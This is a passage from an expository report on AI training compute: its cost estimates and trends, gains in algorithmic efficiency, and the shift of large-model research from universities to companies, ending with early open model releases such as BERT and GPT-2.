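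Competition for records is harder to demonstrate as a motive. Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked at one of the competing laboratories, wrote of a "race" to train larger models, and Microsoft advertised Turing-NLG as the largest model ever published. But the models' sizes alone do not prove that developers were chasing records. A developer following published advice would have built a model as large as Megatron-Turing NLG, which had 530 billion parameters, because the formula of Kaplan and colleagues gives a recommended size of at least 650 billion for the compute used to train it.

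There is direct evidence of commercial motives. Hestness and colleagues wrote that better accuracy improves products, which attracts users and further investment. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 within weeks of publishing the GPT-3 paper. Few-shot learning made this practical, because one model could serve many customers without a new training set for each task. Commercial motives explain less of the growth before 2020, when some of the largest training runs were for systems that played Go and StarCraft II. Selling products also gave developers a reason to keep models small, because larger models cost more to run each time a customer uses them.

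## What the largest training runs cost, and how repeating them became cheaper

Few developers published what their largest training runs cost, so most dollar figures from the decade are outsiders' estimates. Estimators usually start with a run's chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran, and then multiply by a price per chip-hour. The prices they use vary much more than their chip-hour counts.

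### Ways to price a run

The simplest way to estimate the cost of a training run is to use the rental price of the chips. Cloud providers publish hourly rates for each type of chip, which cover the hardware, electricity, maintenance and the provider's profit. Large developers usually own their chips or negotiate private rates, so public prices tend to overstate what they paid. Public prices are a better guide to what an outsider would pay to repeat the run.

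Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, instead calculate how much value the hardware loses during the run. They take the price of a chip, add its share of the server and network, and reduce the total by 28% for each year of age, because newer chips do more work per dollar. The cost of the run is then

hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × 0.32 × chip-hours / 8,760

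A year has 8,760 hours, and a value that declines continuously at a rate of 0.32 per year falls to 72% of its starting level after one year. The cost estimates also cover electricity, including the power used for cooling.

The full cost of a project also includes staff, trial models and failed attempts. This measure is the most complete but requires the most guesswork, and Cottier and colleagues estimated it for only four models.

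None of these methods measures the money needed up front to buy the hardware. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, 20 times the $40 million they estimate for its final training run. The hardware kept most of its value for later work.

### The $4.6 million estimate for GPT-3

The best-known training cost of the decade comes from Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a post on the website of Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs. Li divided GPT-3's training compute by the speed of one V100 chip:

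3.14 × 10^23 FLOP / 28 trillion FLOP/s ≈ 1.12 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 355 years

At Lambda's price of $1.50 an hour, 355 years of chip time cost about $4.7 million, which Li rounded down to $4.6 million.

Li guessed the speed by doubling the V100's peak for 32-bit numbers, 14 trillion FLOP/s, to allow for 16-bit numbers. He knew that the chip's matrix units could run several times faster, but he did not expect real training to benefit fully. His guess of 28 trillion was close to the 24.6 trillion per chip that OpenAI later reported to Patterson and colleagues.

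Changing the speed or the price moves the result a long way:

| Speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | Price per hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 28, Li's assumption | $1.50 | $4.7 million |
| 24.6, the speed OpenAI reported | $1.50 | $5.3 million |
| 24.6 | $2.48, on demand | $8.8 million |
| 24.6 | $0.74, interruptible | $2.6 million |
| 125, the V100's full peak | $1.50 | $1.0 million |

The other two prices are 2019 cloud rates listed in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019). The lower price is for chips that the provider can take back at any moment, which would make them hard to use for a training run that needs thousands of chips working in sync.

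The depreciation method gives a lower figure. Cottier and colleagues list a 2018 price of $11,458 for a V100. Their estimates for the server and network raise this to about $23,900, and a year and a half of depreciation lowers it to about $14,700. An hour of training on one chip then costs $0.54, and GPT-3's 3.55 million chip-hours cost about $1.9 million before electricity. OpenAI trained the model on a Microsoft cluster at a price neither company disclosed, so the true cost could be higher or lower.

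### AlphaGo Zero, AlphaStar and T5

Three other estimates often appear beside GPT-3's, and all of them are weaker.

The $35 million figure for DeepMind's Go program comes from a blog post, *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018). DeepMind had not said how many machines played the training games, so the post inferred the number from the three-day run, in which the program played 4.9 million games and took about 0.4 seconds per move. At 211 moves per game, that would have required 1,595 machines, each with four TPUs. Renting them at $6.50 per TPU-hour would have cost $3 million. The $35 million is for a second run, which lasted 40 days and included 29 million games. Its network was twice as deep, so the post assumed that each move would take twice as long.

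According to the post, this was the cost for someone outside Google, and the rental price probably included a sizable margin. In an early version of their study, Cottier and colleagues estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost only $600,000. Much of the gap comes from the hourly price of a TPU. Google did not sell its TPUs, so Cottier and colleagues estimated that each chip cost the company about $5,000. With their depreciation method, an hour on a first-generation TPU costs roughly $0.20.

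For AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, Epoch AI quotes a 2020 estimate of $12 million without showing the calculation. Two published calculations give about a quarter of that. The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* (2019) and *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) both start from DeepMind's statement that it trained 12 agents for 44 days on 32 TPUs each:

12 × 32 × 1,056 hours × $8 = $3,244,032

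Even this estimate may be too high, because the $8 price covered a unit of four chips. If DeepMind was counting single chips, the cost would be about $0.8 million. Neither calculation includes trial runs, which could explain part of the difference from the $12 million figure.

The $10 million estimate for Google's T5 covers a whole project. In *The Cost of Training NLP Models*, Sharir, Peleg and Shoham (2020) put one run of the largest model at "well above $1.3 million" at list price, then assumed two or three such runs and hundreds of smaller ones. They worked at AI21 Labs, which built language models, but had no inside information about Google's spending. At $8 an hour for four TPU v3 chips, the largest model's 20-day run on 512 chips would cost only about $0.5 million.

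These corrections also change the ranking. The two game-playing systems cost far more than GPT-3 according to the popular figures, but the lower estimates for both are below GPT-3's $1.9 million.

### How fast costs rose

The trend in costs is more reliable than any single estimate, because an error that affects every model equally does not change the growth rate. Cottier and colleagues applied their depreciation method to 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute at its release. The cost of the final training run rose 2.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. At that rate, costs double about every nine months and grow roughly 80-fold in five years.

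Cost estimates based on cloud prices were about twice as high but grew at almost the same rate, 2.5x a year. Growth changed more, rising to about 3x a year, when Cottier and colleagues left out models trained on Google's TPU chips. In every version, cost grew more slowly than frontier training compute, because a dollar bought more computation each year.

Epoch AI's earlier study, *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), reached a quite different result, with costs rising about 3.1x a year across 124 systems but only 1.6x a year among the very large ones. The AlphaGo programs near the start of the large group flattened its trend line, as they did for training compute. Epoch AI now refers readers to the newer study.

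On average, the chips made up 44% of the cost of a final run. The rest of the server accounted for 29%, the network between servers for 17% and electricity for 9%. The estimates leave out the data centre building, its staff and the acquisition of training data.

Individual figures are much less certain than the trend. The true cost could differ from the estimate by a factor of three or four for models trained on GPUs, and by a factor of five for those trained on TPUs. Cottier and colleagues could check their method against reported spending in just two cases. Meta's log for OPT-175B lists 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. Cottier and colleagues estimated $1.5 million at cloud prices and $0.7 million by depreciation. For BLOOM, they inferred from the project's grant that the final run cost about $1.2 million, and they estimated $2 million at cloud prices and $0.8 million to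 $0.9 million by depreciation. The depreciation estimate was too low both times, though the hourly rate in Meta's log was approximate.

### Experiments and staff

Developers have to find settings that work before they start a final run, and many attempts fail. Strubell and colleagues used the full records of one of their own projects, a program that analyses the grammar of sentences, to measure how much computing this work takes. Over 172 days they ran 4,789 training jobs, which used 27 years of GPU time.

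| Work | Jobs | Cloud cost | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training one model | 1 | $52 to $175 | $5 |
| Tuning the model for a new dataset | 24 | $1,238 to $4,205 | $118 |
| The whole project | 4,789 | $103,000 to $350,000 | $9,870 |

The project cost about 2,000 times as much as one training run. Buying the roughly 58 GPUs it needed would have cost about $145,000, and the team could have reused them.

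Sharir and colleagues used a much smaller multiple for BERT-style models. They assumed two configurations with ten runs each, so the full cost is 20 times that of one run:

| Parameters | One run | With tuning and repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 110 million | $2,500 | $50,000 |
| 340 million | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| 1.5 billion | $80,000 | $1.6 million |

The multiple is smaller still for the largest models. The seven smaller versions of GPT-3 added only 14% to the compute of the main run, although OpenAI must also have run experiments it did not report. Meta's team put the total cost of OPT-175B at about twice that of its largest run, and the smaller BLOOM models used 63% of that project's compute. Cottier and colleagues estimated from such cases that developing a large model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, with a median of 2.2.

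The multiple falls because nobody could afford to train a model like GPT-3 thousands of times. Developers tuned mostly on small models and used scaling laws to predict how larger ones would behave. This saved a great deal of money, but an error at small scale could carry over to the expensive run, as happened with the first scaling laws.

Staff were the other large expense. For GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues estimate that researchers and engineers accounted for 29% to 49% of the total cost, including their shares in the company. Computing hardware made up 47% to 64% and electricity only 2% to 6%. The staff figures are rough because, for most of the models, the researchers assumed that a typical listed contributor spent a fifth of their working time on the project, and they took pay from two websites that collect salary data.

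The hardware cost of the whole development process rose from about $4 million for GPT-3 to $90 million for GPT-4. The share spent on staff hardly changed, so staff spending must have risen about as steeply.

### Less compute for the same result

Any given result became cheaper to repeat, even as record training runs became more expensive. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much of the drop in cost came from better methods alone. Their target was AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, where the network's five best guesses included the correct category for 79.1% of images. They trained newer networks, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each needed to reach that target.

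Training a network to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, so the compute required halved about every 16 months. Such a reduction can come from making fewer passes over the training images or from using fewer operations per pass.

| Network | Saving from fewer passes | Saving per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11x | 0.38x | 4.3x |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2x | 1.35x | 11x |
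| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5x | 5.5x | 25x |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22x | 2.0x | 44x |

GoogLeNet, from 2014, used more than twice as many operations per pass as AlexNet, but it learned so much faster that it needed less compute in total to match AlexNet's accuracy. Hernandez and Brown credit the overall gain to several design changes, including batch normalisation, which keeps the values inside a network in a steady range, and sparser connections between layers. Choosing a network of the right size for the target also helped, as when shrinking a ResNet-50 halved the compute it needed to match AlexNet.

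The factor of 44 depends on details of the comparison. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its creators had stopped there, the factor would have been 30. Hernandez and Brown also lowered the learning rate more smoothly than usual in the newer networks, which often improved their results by a factor of two to four. On the other hand, they did not count the gains from 16-bit arithmetic and better use of the chips.

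Their other comparisons showed faster progress in translation and games, and about the same pace in matching ResNet-50's accuracy on images:

| Earlier system | Later system | Task | Less compute | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq | Transformer | Translation | 61x | 3 years |
| GNMT | Transformer | Translation | 9x | 1 year |
| ResNet-50 | EfficientNet | Images | 10x | 4 years |
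| AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | Go | 8x | 1 year |
| OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five, retrained | Dota 2 | 5x | 2 months |

The last two rows mostly show one laboratory improving its own recent work, so they say little about the pace of a whole field.

Dollar savings could be greater, because cheaper cloud computing and better hardware added to the gains from algorithms. In DAWNBench, a public contest, the cost of training an image classifier to ResNet-50's accuracy fell from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year. Some of the methods behind record runs also worked at a much smaller scale. *OLIVAW* (2021) describes an Othello program trained with AlphaGo Zero's approach on ordinary hardware and free cloud services. The program reached the level of the best human players, though Othello is much simpler than Go.

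One objection is that these measurements cover only tasks that somebody had already solved. A commenter on *The Colliding Exponentials of AI*, a forum post that extrapolated the trend to 2030, argued that speeding up a known solution is far easier than finding one, so the gains might not carry over to unsolved problems. OpenAI had partly conceded this in its summary of the research, which describes how a new ability first takes a great deal of compute and later refinements reduce the amount needed. But Hernandez and Brown thought their method underestimated progress, since it doesn't count the ideas that made a result possible in the first place.

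### Language models

Later estimates for language models are much higher than the rate for images. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so the compute needed for a given level of performance halves in less than five months. At that pace, matching a three-year-old model would take about 1/200 of the compute its developers used.

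These gains may not be available to everyone. Gundlach and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the improvement appears only at large scale. The savings they measured from individual innovations on small models explained only a small part of the total. Most of the total came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, whose advantage grows with compute.

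Scaling laws show how that can happen. Suppose an old and a new method perform equally well with one unit of compute, and loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.05 for the old method and 0.06 for the new one. To match the new method at C units, the old one needs C^(0.06/0.05), or C^1.2, units. It therefore needs about 4 times as much compute as the new method at a thousand units, and about 16 times as much at a million. A developer with a large budget would measure much more progress than a group that trained only small models.

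### Following on a constant budget

Together, the two trends determine how long a group with a fixed budget would have to wait to repeat a record training run. Suppose its budget is a hundredth of the run's original cost. If the compute needed for the same result halves every 16 months, and the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.46 years, the cost of repeating the run falls by a factor of about 2.2 each year. The group could then afford it after nearly six years. If the compute needed instead fell sixfold each year, the wait would be a little over two years.

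But the leaders' spending rises 2.4x a year, so the group has to wait longer to match each new record. The wait grows by about 13 months with each year's record at the slower rate of progress, and by about five months at the faster rate. Better algorithms shorten the wait but don't let the group overtake the leaders, who can use them too.

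## Which research groups trained the largest models

University groups trained most of the models that used unusually large amounts of compute in the early 2010s, but very few ten years later. Companies took the record for the single largest run sooner. In Epoch AI's list, a company trained the largest notable model of every year from 2012 to 2021, sometimes with university co-authors. Google or its sister company DeepMind trained eight of those ten models.

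### The shift from universities to companies

Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, sorted about 650 notable models by the kind of organisation that built them. They counted a model as large-scale if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. Academic groups made about 65% of the large-scale models in the early 2010s but only about 10% in the early 2020s. Company teams working alone have made most of them since 2017, and their share reached about 81% in 2022. Joint teams have made about 20% since 2012, up from single digits in the early 2000s.

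Other measures moved in the same direction but by different amounts. Several come from *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI*, an article published by the US think tank Brookings.

| Measure | Earlier share | Later share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale models from academic groups | 65% (early 2010s) | 10% (early 2020s) | Besiroglu and colleagues |
| Biggest models from industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) | Brookings |
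| Leading results on 20 benchmarks from industry, alone or with universities | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) | Brookings |
| Papers at ten leading AI conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) | Brookings |

Industry's share of the biggest models (96%) is higher than its share of large-scale models (81%) mainly because the first group is much smaller. The 96% figure covers only the ten biggest models each year, averaged over three years, so about one model in that period came from outside industry. The 81% figure covers the top quarter of models, which includes many smaller runs that a well-funded university could still afford. The two figures also rank models differently, one by parameters and the other by training compute.

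Much of the remaining difference may come from how joint projects are counted. The 81% includes only models that companies made alone. If academic groups made about 10% of large-scale models, companies presumably helped make most of the other 90%, which is not far from 96%.

Definitions of an industry model or paper vary too. According to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* (2026), Epoch AI calls a project a collaboration only if at least 30% of its authors come from industry and at least 30% from academia. A model with eight company authors and two university authors therefore counts as industry. In the conference figures, a paper counts towards industry's share if it has at least one company author.

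To avoid exaggerating the shift, Besiroglu and colleagues left out models that are in Epoch AI's dataset only because many people use them, including Stable Diffusion and DALL-E. Companies make most of these models.

The shift was most pronounced among large models trained on unlabelled data, such as language models. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies working alone made 16 and academic institutions working alone made one. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) also attributes almost all of the most compute-intensive training runs to industry, and puts Google, OpenAI and Meta in the lead. These studies all rely on Epoch AI's data for the largest models, so they do not independently confirm each other.

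### Hardware and code in conference papers

Most AI papers do not present a record-setting model, so Besiroglu and colleagues also recorded the hardware described in ordinary papers from NeurIPS 2021, one of the main machine-learning conferences. On average, groups with industry authors used hardware with about five times the peak speed of other groups' hardware. About 30% of the industry teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team, while some other industry teams had hardware no better than a typical university group's.

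It is unclear how many papers this comparison covers. The chart's caption gives 2,333, but the method section describes a random sample of 519, from which the researchers could work out the training compute of 109 models. An average can also hide a lot of variation, since a few teams with very large clusters would raise it considerably.

Industry's image recognition models had on average 29 times as many parameters as academic ones in 2021, according to Brookings. The difference in compute may have been larger or smaller, because parameter counts are a poor guide to how much compute image networks use. Canada's national computing service provides more direct evidence that academics were short of compute. Academic demand for its GPUs grew 25-fold from 2013, and in recent years the service could meet only 20% of that demand.

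Besiroglu and colleagues give other reasons for the gap besides money. Large clusters need specialised engineers, whereas PhD students usually work alone or in small teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run major cloud services, which can give their researchers computing time free or at a discount. Many academics also study questions that do not require much compute, so some of the gap reflects what they want to work on.

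Company researchers were also less likely to publish their code. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models, 73% came with code. After adjusting for the year and the number of authors, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the odds of publishing code were 22% as high for all-industry papers as for all-academic ones. Since 81% of all-academic papers came with code, this implies a rate of about 49% for all-industry papers. The sample is small, so the true difference could be much larger or smaller than 32 percentage points.

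### A protein model and the Chinese institutes

The largest model of this kind from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, a 2020 model with billions of parameters, trained on protein sequences. Its developers used public supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that training it took less than 1% of the compute used to train industry's largest model.

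Chinese research organisations produced a notable fraction of the large models made outside industry. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which developed Wu Dao 2.0, is a government-sponsored laboratory with far more money and compute than most public institutes. The gap between companies and other researchers may therefore have been smaller in China, but ordinary university departments there did not necessarily have the unusually generous state support that gave these laboratories their compute.

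### Did deep learning crowd out lower-ranked universities?

Ahmed and Wahed (2020) argue in *The De-democratization of AI* that the need for compute also divided universities, with elite universities gaining from deep learning and lower-ranked ones losing their place at leading conferences. Their evidence comes from 171,394 papers published at 57 computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019.

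"The De-democratization of AI" (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) treats AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest as a natural experiment. Few people had expected the win, and it suddenly made GPUs essential in AI but not in most other branches of computer science. If AI conferences then changed in ways that other computer science conferences did not, deep learning is a plausible cause.

The difficulty is knowing how the AI conferences would have developed without AlexNet. Ahmed and Wahed estimate this with a generalised synthetic control, which builds an artificial comparison for each of ten AI conferences out of 47 others:

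1. It finds patterns over time that the 47 other conferences share.
2. It uses the years before 2012 to measure how strongly each AI conference followed those patterns.
3. It extends the patterns past 2012 to predict how many papers a given group, such as large companies, would have published at each AI conference.
4. It subtracts the prediction from the actual number and averages the differences.

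Suppose the shared pattern has values of 10, 12 and 14 in three years before 2012, and an AI conference has 20, 24 and 28 company papers in those years. The conference's paper counts are twice the pattern's values, so if the pattern reaches 16 in a later year, the predicted number of company papers is 32. If the actual number is 80, the estimated effect is the difference of 48 papers. The full model can combine several patterns and adjusts for the total number of papers at each conference.

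The estimates below are the average change in papers per conference per year. In the main estimate, a paper counts once for every group with at least one author on it. The weighted version divides each paper among its authors and their affiliations. The last column repeats the main estimate with the US News university ranking instead of the QS one. An asterisk marks results that are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

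| Group | Main estimate | Weighted by author | US News ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | +46.6 | +26.0 | |
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 | +22.1 | |
| Universities ranked 1 to 50 | +40.2 | +18.3 | +19.0 |
| Universities ranked 51 to 100 | +4.2* | −6.1 | +6.4 |
| Universities ranked 101 to 200 | −0.1* | −6.2 | −7.1* |
| Universities ranked 201 to 300 | −14.3 | −11.9 | −14.9 |
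| Universities ranked 301 to 500 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −4.2* |

The gains for companies and elite universities and the loss for universities ranked 201 to 300 appear in every version of the analysis. One passage of the paper puts that loss at 8 papers, but the regression results consistently give 12 to 15. Results for the groups in between depend on the method. Using a ranking from 2011, which the events of 2012 could not have affected, produces results similar to the main estimate.

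These losses are shortfalls from the model's prediction. Because AI conferences grew rapidly after 2012, a university could publish more papers than before and still fall short. Ahmed and Wahed also found that most groups other than companies kept a fairly stable share of the deep-learning papers at these conferences, which fits poorly with the idea that companies pushed these groups out.

### The assumptions behind the estimate

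The method works only if, without the events of 2012, AI conferences would have kept following the same patterns as the other conferences. Ahmed and Wahed tested this by pretending that the breakthrough had happened in 2009, and found no effect over the next three years. They also found no effect when they applied the method to two software-engineering conferences instead of the AI ones. Both results support 2012 as a real turning point for AI.

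The comparison is also valid only if deep learning did not affect the other conferences, which is harder to defend. If a company moves ten papers from a database conference to an AI conference, the actual number at the AI conference rises and the comparison number falls, so the same papers count twice toward the estimated gain. Ahmed and Wahed accept that this could exaggerate the later gains for companies, but they consider it unlikely to explain those gains because companies were publishing less research in most other fields.

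Even if these assumptions hold, the estimate does not isolate the effect of compute, because it also includes everything else that followed from the 2012 breakthrough, such as new investment, higher salaries and commercial interest.

Ahmed and Wahed ran a separate regression using OpenAI's estimates of the compute used by well-known models. They found that growth in compute after 2012 was associated with more papers from companies and slightly fewer from universities ranked below 100. But the regression uses a single compute figure per year for all organisations, so anything else that rose steadily after 2012 could produce the same result.

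The compute figures are also doubtful. The series reaches 186,000 petaflop/s-days in 2019 because it extends the earlier trend. AlphaStar, the largest training run of that year in Epoch AI's list, used about 1,300.

Their analysis of abstracts is more relevant to this question. At AAAI, another large AI conference, papers from technology companies and elite universities mentioned GPUs more often between 2012 and 2018. Papers from universities ranked 301 to 500 referred more often to older methods and to the cost of computation. A lack of hardware at those universities could explain this, though they may also have lacked people trained in deep learning.

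Besiroglu and colleagues found a similar pattern in about 1.2 million publications on 25 machine-learning topics. From 2012 to 2021, a 10% rise in compute-related words in a topic's abstracts was associated with a 1.7% fall in the proportion of papers from academic-only teams. For language modelling, the fall was 2.8%. The researchers chose the words from the abstracts of papers on models with high training compute, and the list includes "GPT", "Megatron" and "GShard", all names of company systems. Some of the association may therefore come from the choice of words, although other reasonable lists gave broadly similar results.

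### Hiring, data and money

Companies also competed with universities for researchers. In North America, the share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020, according to Brookings. In the life sciences, the share was between 30% and 40% over the same period. The number of AI professors leaving US computer science departments for companies has grown eightfold since 2006. Losing one experienced professor could end most of a small department's deep-learning research, regardless of its hardware.

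Large internet companies also had data that universities could not collect, and they could spend far more. Brookings reports that US federal agencies spent $1.5 billion on AI in 2021, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. Companies could spend their money on chips, salaries and data, so it is hard to separate the effects of each using publication counts.

Ahmed and Wahed write that even elite universities lacked compute and large datasets, yet these universities gained about 40 papers per conference each year. Joint papers by companies and the top 50 universities rose by about 26, which could account for up to two-thirds of that gain. A university could obtain compute through these collaborations, but a company might choose its partners for their skilled researchers. Either way, compute and talent would have reinforced each other.

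Most of the companies' gains also came from joint papers with universities, which rose by 41 per conference each year, while company-only papers rose by 8. Some joint papers may reflect hiring, because many prominent researchers have two employers. Yann LeCun, for example, worked for both New York University and Facebook, so a single paper by him counted for both a university and a company.

Microsoft published 3,302 papers at the leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2019, slightly more than all historically Black and Hispanic-serving institutions in the United States combined. Ahmed and Wahed found no measurable effect of deep learning on the historically Black institutions, perhaps because they were already publishing so little in AI before 2012.

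There is fairly strong evidence that AI publishing became more concentrated after 2012, but much weaker evidence that compute was the main cause. Compute's role in training the largest models is hard to dispute, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls unequal access to it a main driver of the divide in AI research and development. But hiring could explain much of the concentration in conference publishing.

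### What researchers said held them back

For *Resource Democratization* (2024), Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in the United States in mid-2022 and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. About two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked in academia and 29% in industry.

| Question | Talent | Data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to their most significant project | 90% | 51% | 52% |
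| First spending priority if their budget doubled | 52% | About 20% | About 20% |

Researchers had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. Although 43% had never rejected a project for lack of compute over the previous two years, 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason.

Academic and industry researchers differed less than studies of large models suggest. Academics spent less money on compute for their most demanding project, but the two groups reported similar numbers of GPU-hours. Academics were more likely to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it, though they were not significantly more worried that a lack of compute would limit their future contributions.

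An hour on a cheap card counts the same in GPU-hours as an hour on a datacentre chip that is many times faster. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but still prefer GPU-hours to cost, because many academics use machines their university has already paid for and may report spending nothing.

The sample also has limits. The 533 respondents were less than 2% of the roughly 31,000 people on the researchers' list. Very few people were training models near the record, so the survey could provide little information about them. It also missed anyone who had already left AI research for lack of resources.

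Researchers may also avoid projects that need more compute than they have. One respondent wanted more compute but was "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked". Researchers who never plan to train a large language model will rarely have to abandon a project for lack of chips. They may have as much worthwhile work as before, but they leave certain questions to those with more hardware.

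Researchers who already used a lot of compute were the main exception in the survey. They worried more about future access and changed their plans more often because of it. Academics among the heaviest users were the most concerned. Gelles and colleagues conclude that compute is the main limit for only a small minority, most clearly those who develop large general-purpose models. This supports the idea of a divide at the top but contradicts the idea that compute is the main problem for most researchers.

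### Important ideas that needed little compute

Several of the decade's most influential methods came from small experiments. In an appendix to its 2018 analysis, OpenAI lists six of them with rough estimates of their training compute. The last column shows how long the same training would take on one V100 chip at 30% of its peak speed.

| Idea | Developed at | Training compute (petaflop/s-days) | Time on one V100 |
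|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Google | 0.089 | 2.4 days |
| Attention for translation (2014) | Universities in Bremen and Montreal | 0.018 | 12 hours |
| Generative adversarial networks (2014) | University of Montreal | Less than 0.006 | Under 4 hours |
| Adam (2014) | Universities of Amsterdam and Toronto | Less than 0.0007 | Under 30 minutes |
| Word2Vec (2013) | Google | Less than 0.00045 | Under 20 minutes |
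| Variational autoencoders (2013) | University of Amsterdam | Less than 0.0000055 | Under 15 seconds |

Generative adversarial networks train one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones. Variational autoencoders learn to compress data into a few numbers and can then generate new examples. Both became standard ways of generating images. Four of the six ideas came from universities.

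GPT-3 took about 41,000 times as much compute to train as the original transformer, but its developers relied on three of the six ideas in the table: the transformer, attention and Adam. A university group could have done the training for any of the six ideas with ordinary equipment.

These figures leave out trial runs and failed ideas. OpenAI also picked the six as examples, so they do not show how often important ideas need little compute. Developers learned how valuable some of them were only by scaling them up. The transformer was a better translation system in 2017, but developers learned that the same design could perform many tasks from a few examples only after building models like GPT-3. Groups without large budgets could invent such a method but could not easily test it at full scale.

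### Papers and models since 2021

The survey and these small experiments cover a different part of the field from the figures on large models, so they do not contradict those figures. Most AI researchers do not train large models from scratch. Recent data show how far the two kinds of work have separated.

Academic teams still write most AI papers. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) counts AI preprints, which are papers posted online before or without formal review. Among those with a known affiliation, academic-only teams wrote 62% in 2021 and 65% in 2025. Industry-only teams wrote about 9% in both years, and mixed teams wrote the rest. The affiliation was unknown for about a third of the preprints, but in a hand-checked sample of these from 2025, 62% were academic.

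Academics lead more papers than industry researchers do even on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies mostly train. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, examined papers from eight leading conferences. Foundation models were the subject of 2% of accepted papers in 2022 and 35% in 2024. Of the papers they collected, 4,851 had a senior author from academia and 1,425 had one from industry, although Google and Microsoft published more than any single university.

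Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, most commonly NVIDIA's A100. The average was 46, because a few papers used far more than the rest. Four A100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need about 20 years to repeat GPT-3's training. Only 13% of the papers focused on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from general data, and these used significantly more GPUs than the others. Nearly half studied how finished models behave or how to run them.

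Hao and colleagues found no strong link between the number of GPUs and whether a paper came from academia or industry. But when they accounted for chip speed, industry dominated the top of the range. This fits the doubts about GPU-hours in the earlier survey.

The hardware figures are incomplete because only 17% of the papers stated the number of GPUs used. The team extracted this information with a language model, which missed many of the figures. In 46% of cases, authors who answered a follow-up survey reported using more GPUs than their paper stated, often because the paper left out some experiments.

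More compute was associated with more citations, especially when the researchers measured compute by speed. Rejected papers at one conference used somewhat less compute than accepted ones, but the two groups overlapped almost completely. The project's website, *Chasing Compute*, emphasises acceptance rates, and the paper's abstract citations. Neither result shows that compute caused success, since well-equipped institutions also tend to have well-known researchers. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) argues the claim in its title for papers at leading language-processing conferences.

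*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that industry made nearly 90% of notable models in 2024 and that academia made none on its own. Of the 95 notable models Stanford HAI counts for 2025, 87 came from industry, five from joint teams, one from academia and two from other organisations. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together made 42 of them. From 2014 to 2025, Google made 191 notable models, while Stanford and Tsinghua, the leading universities, made 26 each.

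Industry's 92% share in 2025 is not directly comparable with its 81% share in 2022. The 2025 figure covers all notable models rather than only the top quarter by compute, and Epoch AI's rules now admit models because of their cost or number of users, which favours companies. The count for academia also understates universities' role. Tsinghua contributed to four notable models in 2025, as many as the Chinese company DeepSeek, though at most one of Tsinghua's four could have been purely academic.

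## How groups without large budgets took part

Research groups that could not pay for a large training run could still work on large models if someone else supplied the model, the chips or both. Companies released some models and sold access to others, volunteers pooled donated computing time, and governments slowly began to provide their own machines.

### Studying released models

Google published BERT's weights in 2018 for anyone to download. Training BERT-Large had taken four days on 64 TPU chips. According to Devlin and colleagues, adapting the finished model to a new task took at most a few hours on one GPU.

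BERT became a standard starting point for language research, and the study of BERT itself was nicknamed "BERTology". Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers. They counted papers that examined or modified BERT but not those that only compared another model with it, so the total number of papers using BERT was higher.

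Researchers with a copy of the weights could inspect the values inside the network, remove parts of it or train it further. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), for example, found that BERT lost little accuracy when they removed many of its attention heads. But to learn how different training text or a different design would have changed BERT, researchers would have had to train it again from scratch.

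### Access through a company's interface

In February 2019, OpenAI released only the smallest of four versions of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the largest to produce fake news and spam. It released the others in stages, ending with the full model in November. By then, two recent graduates of Brown University had trained and published their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing from Google.

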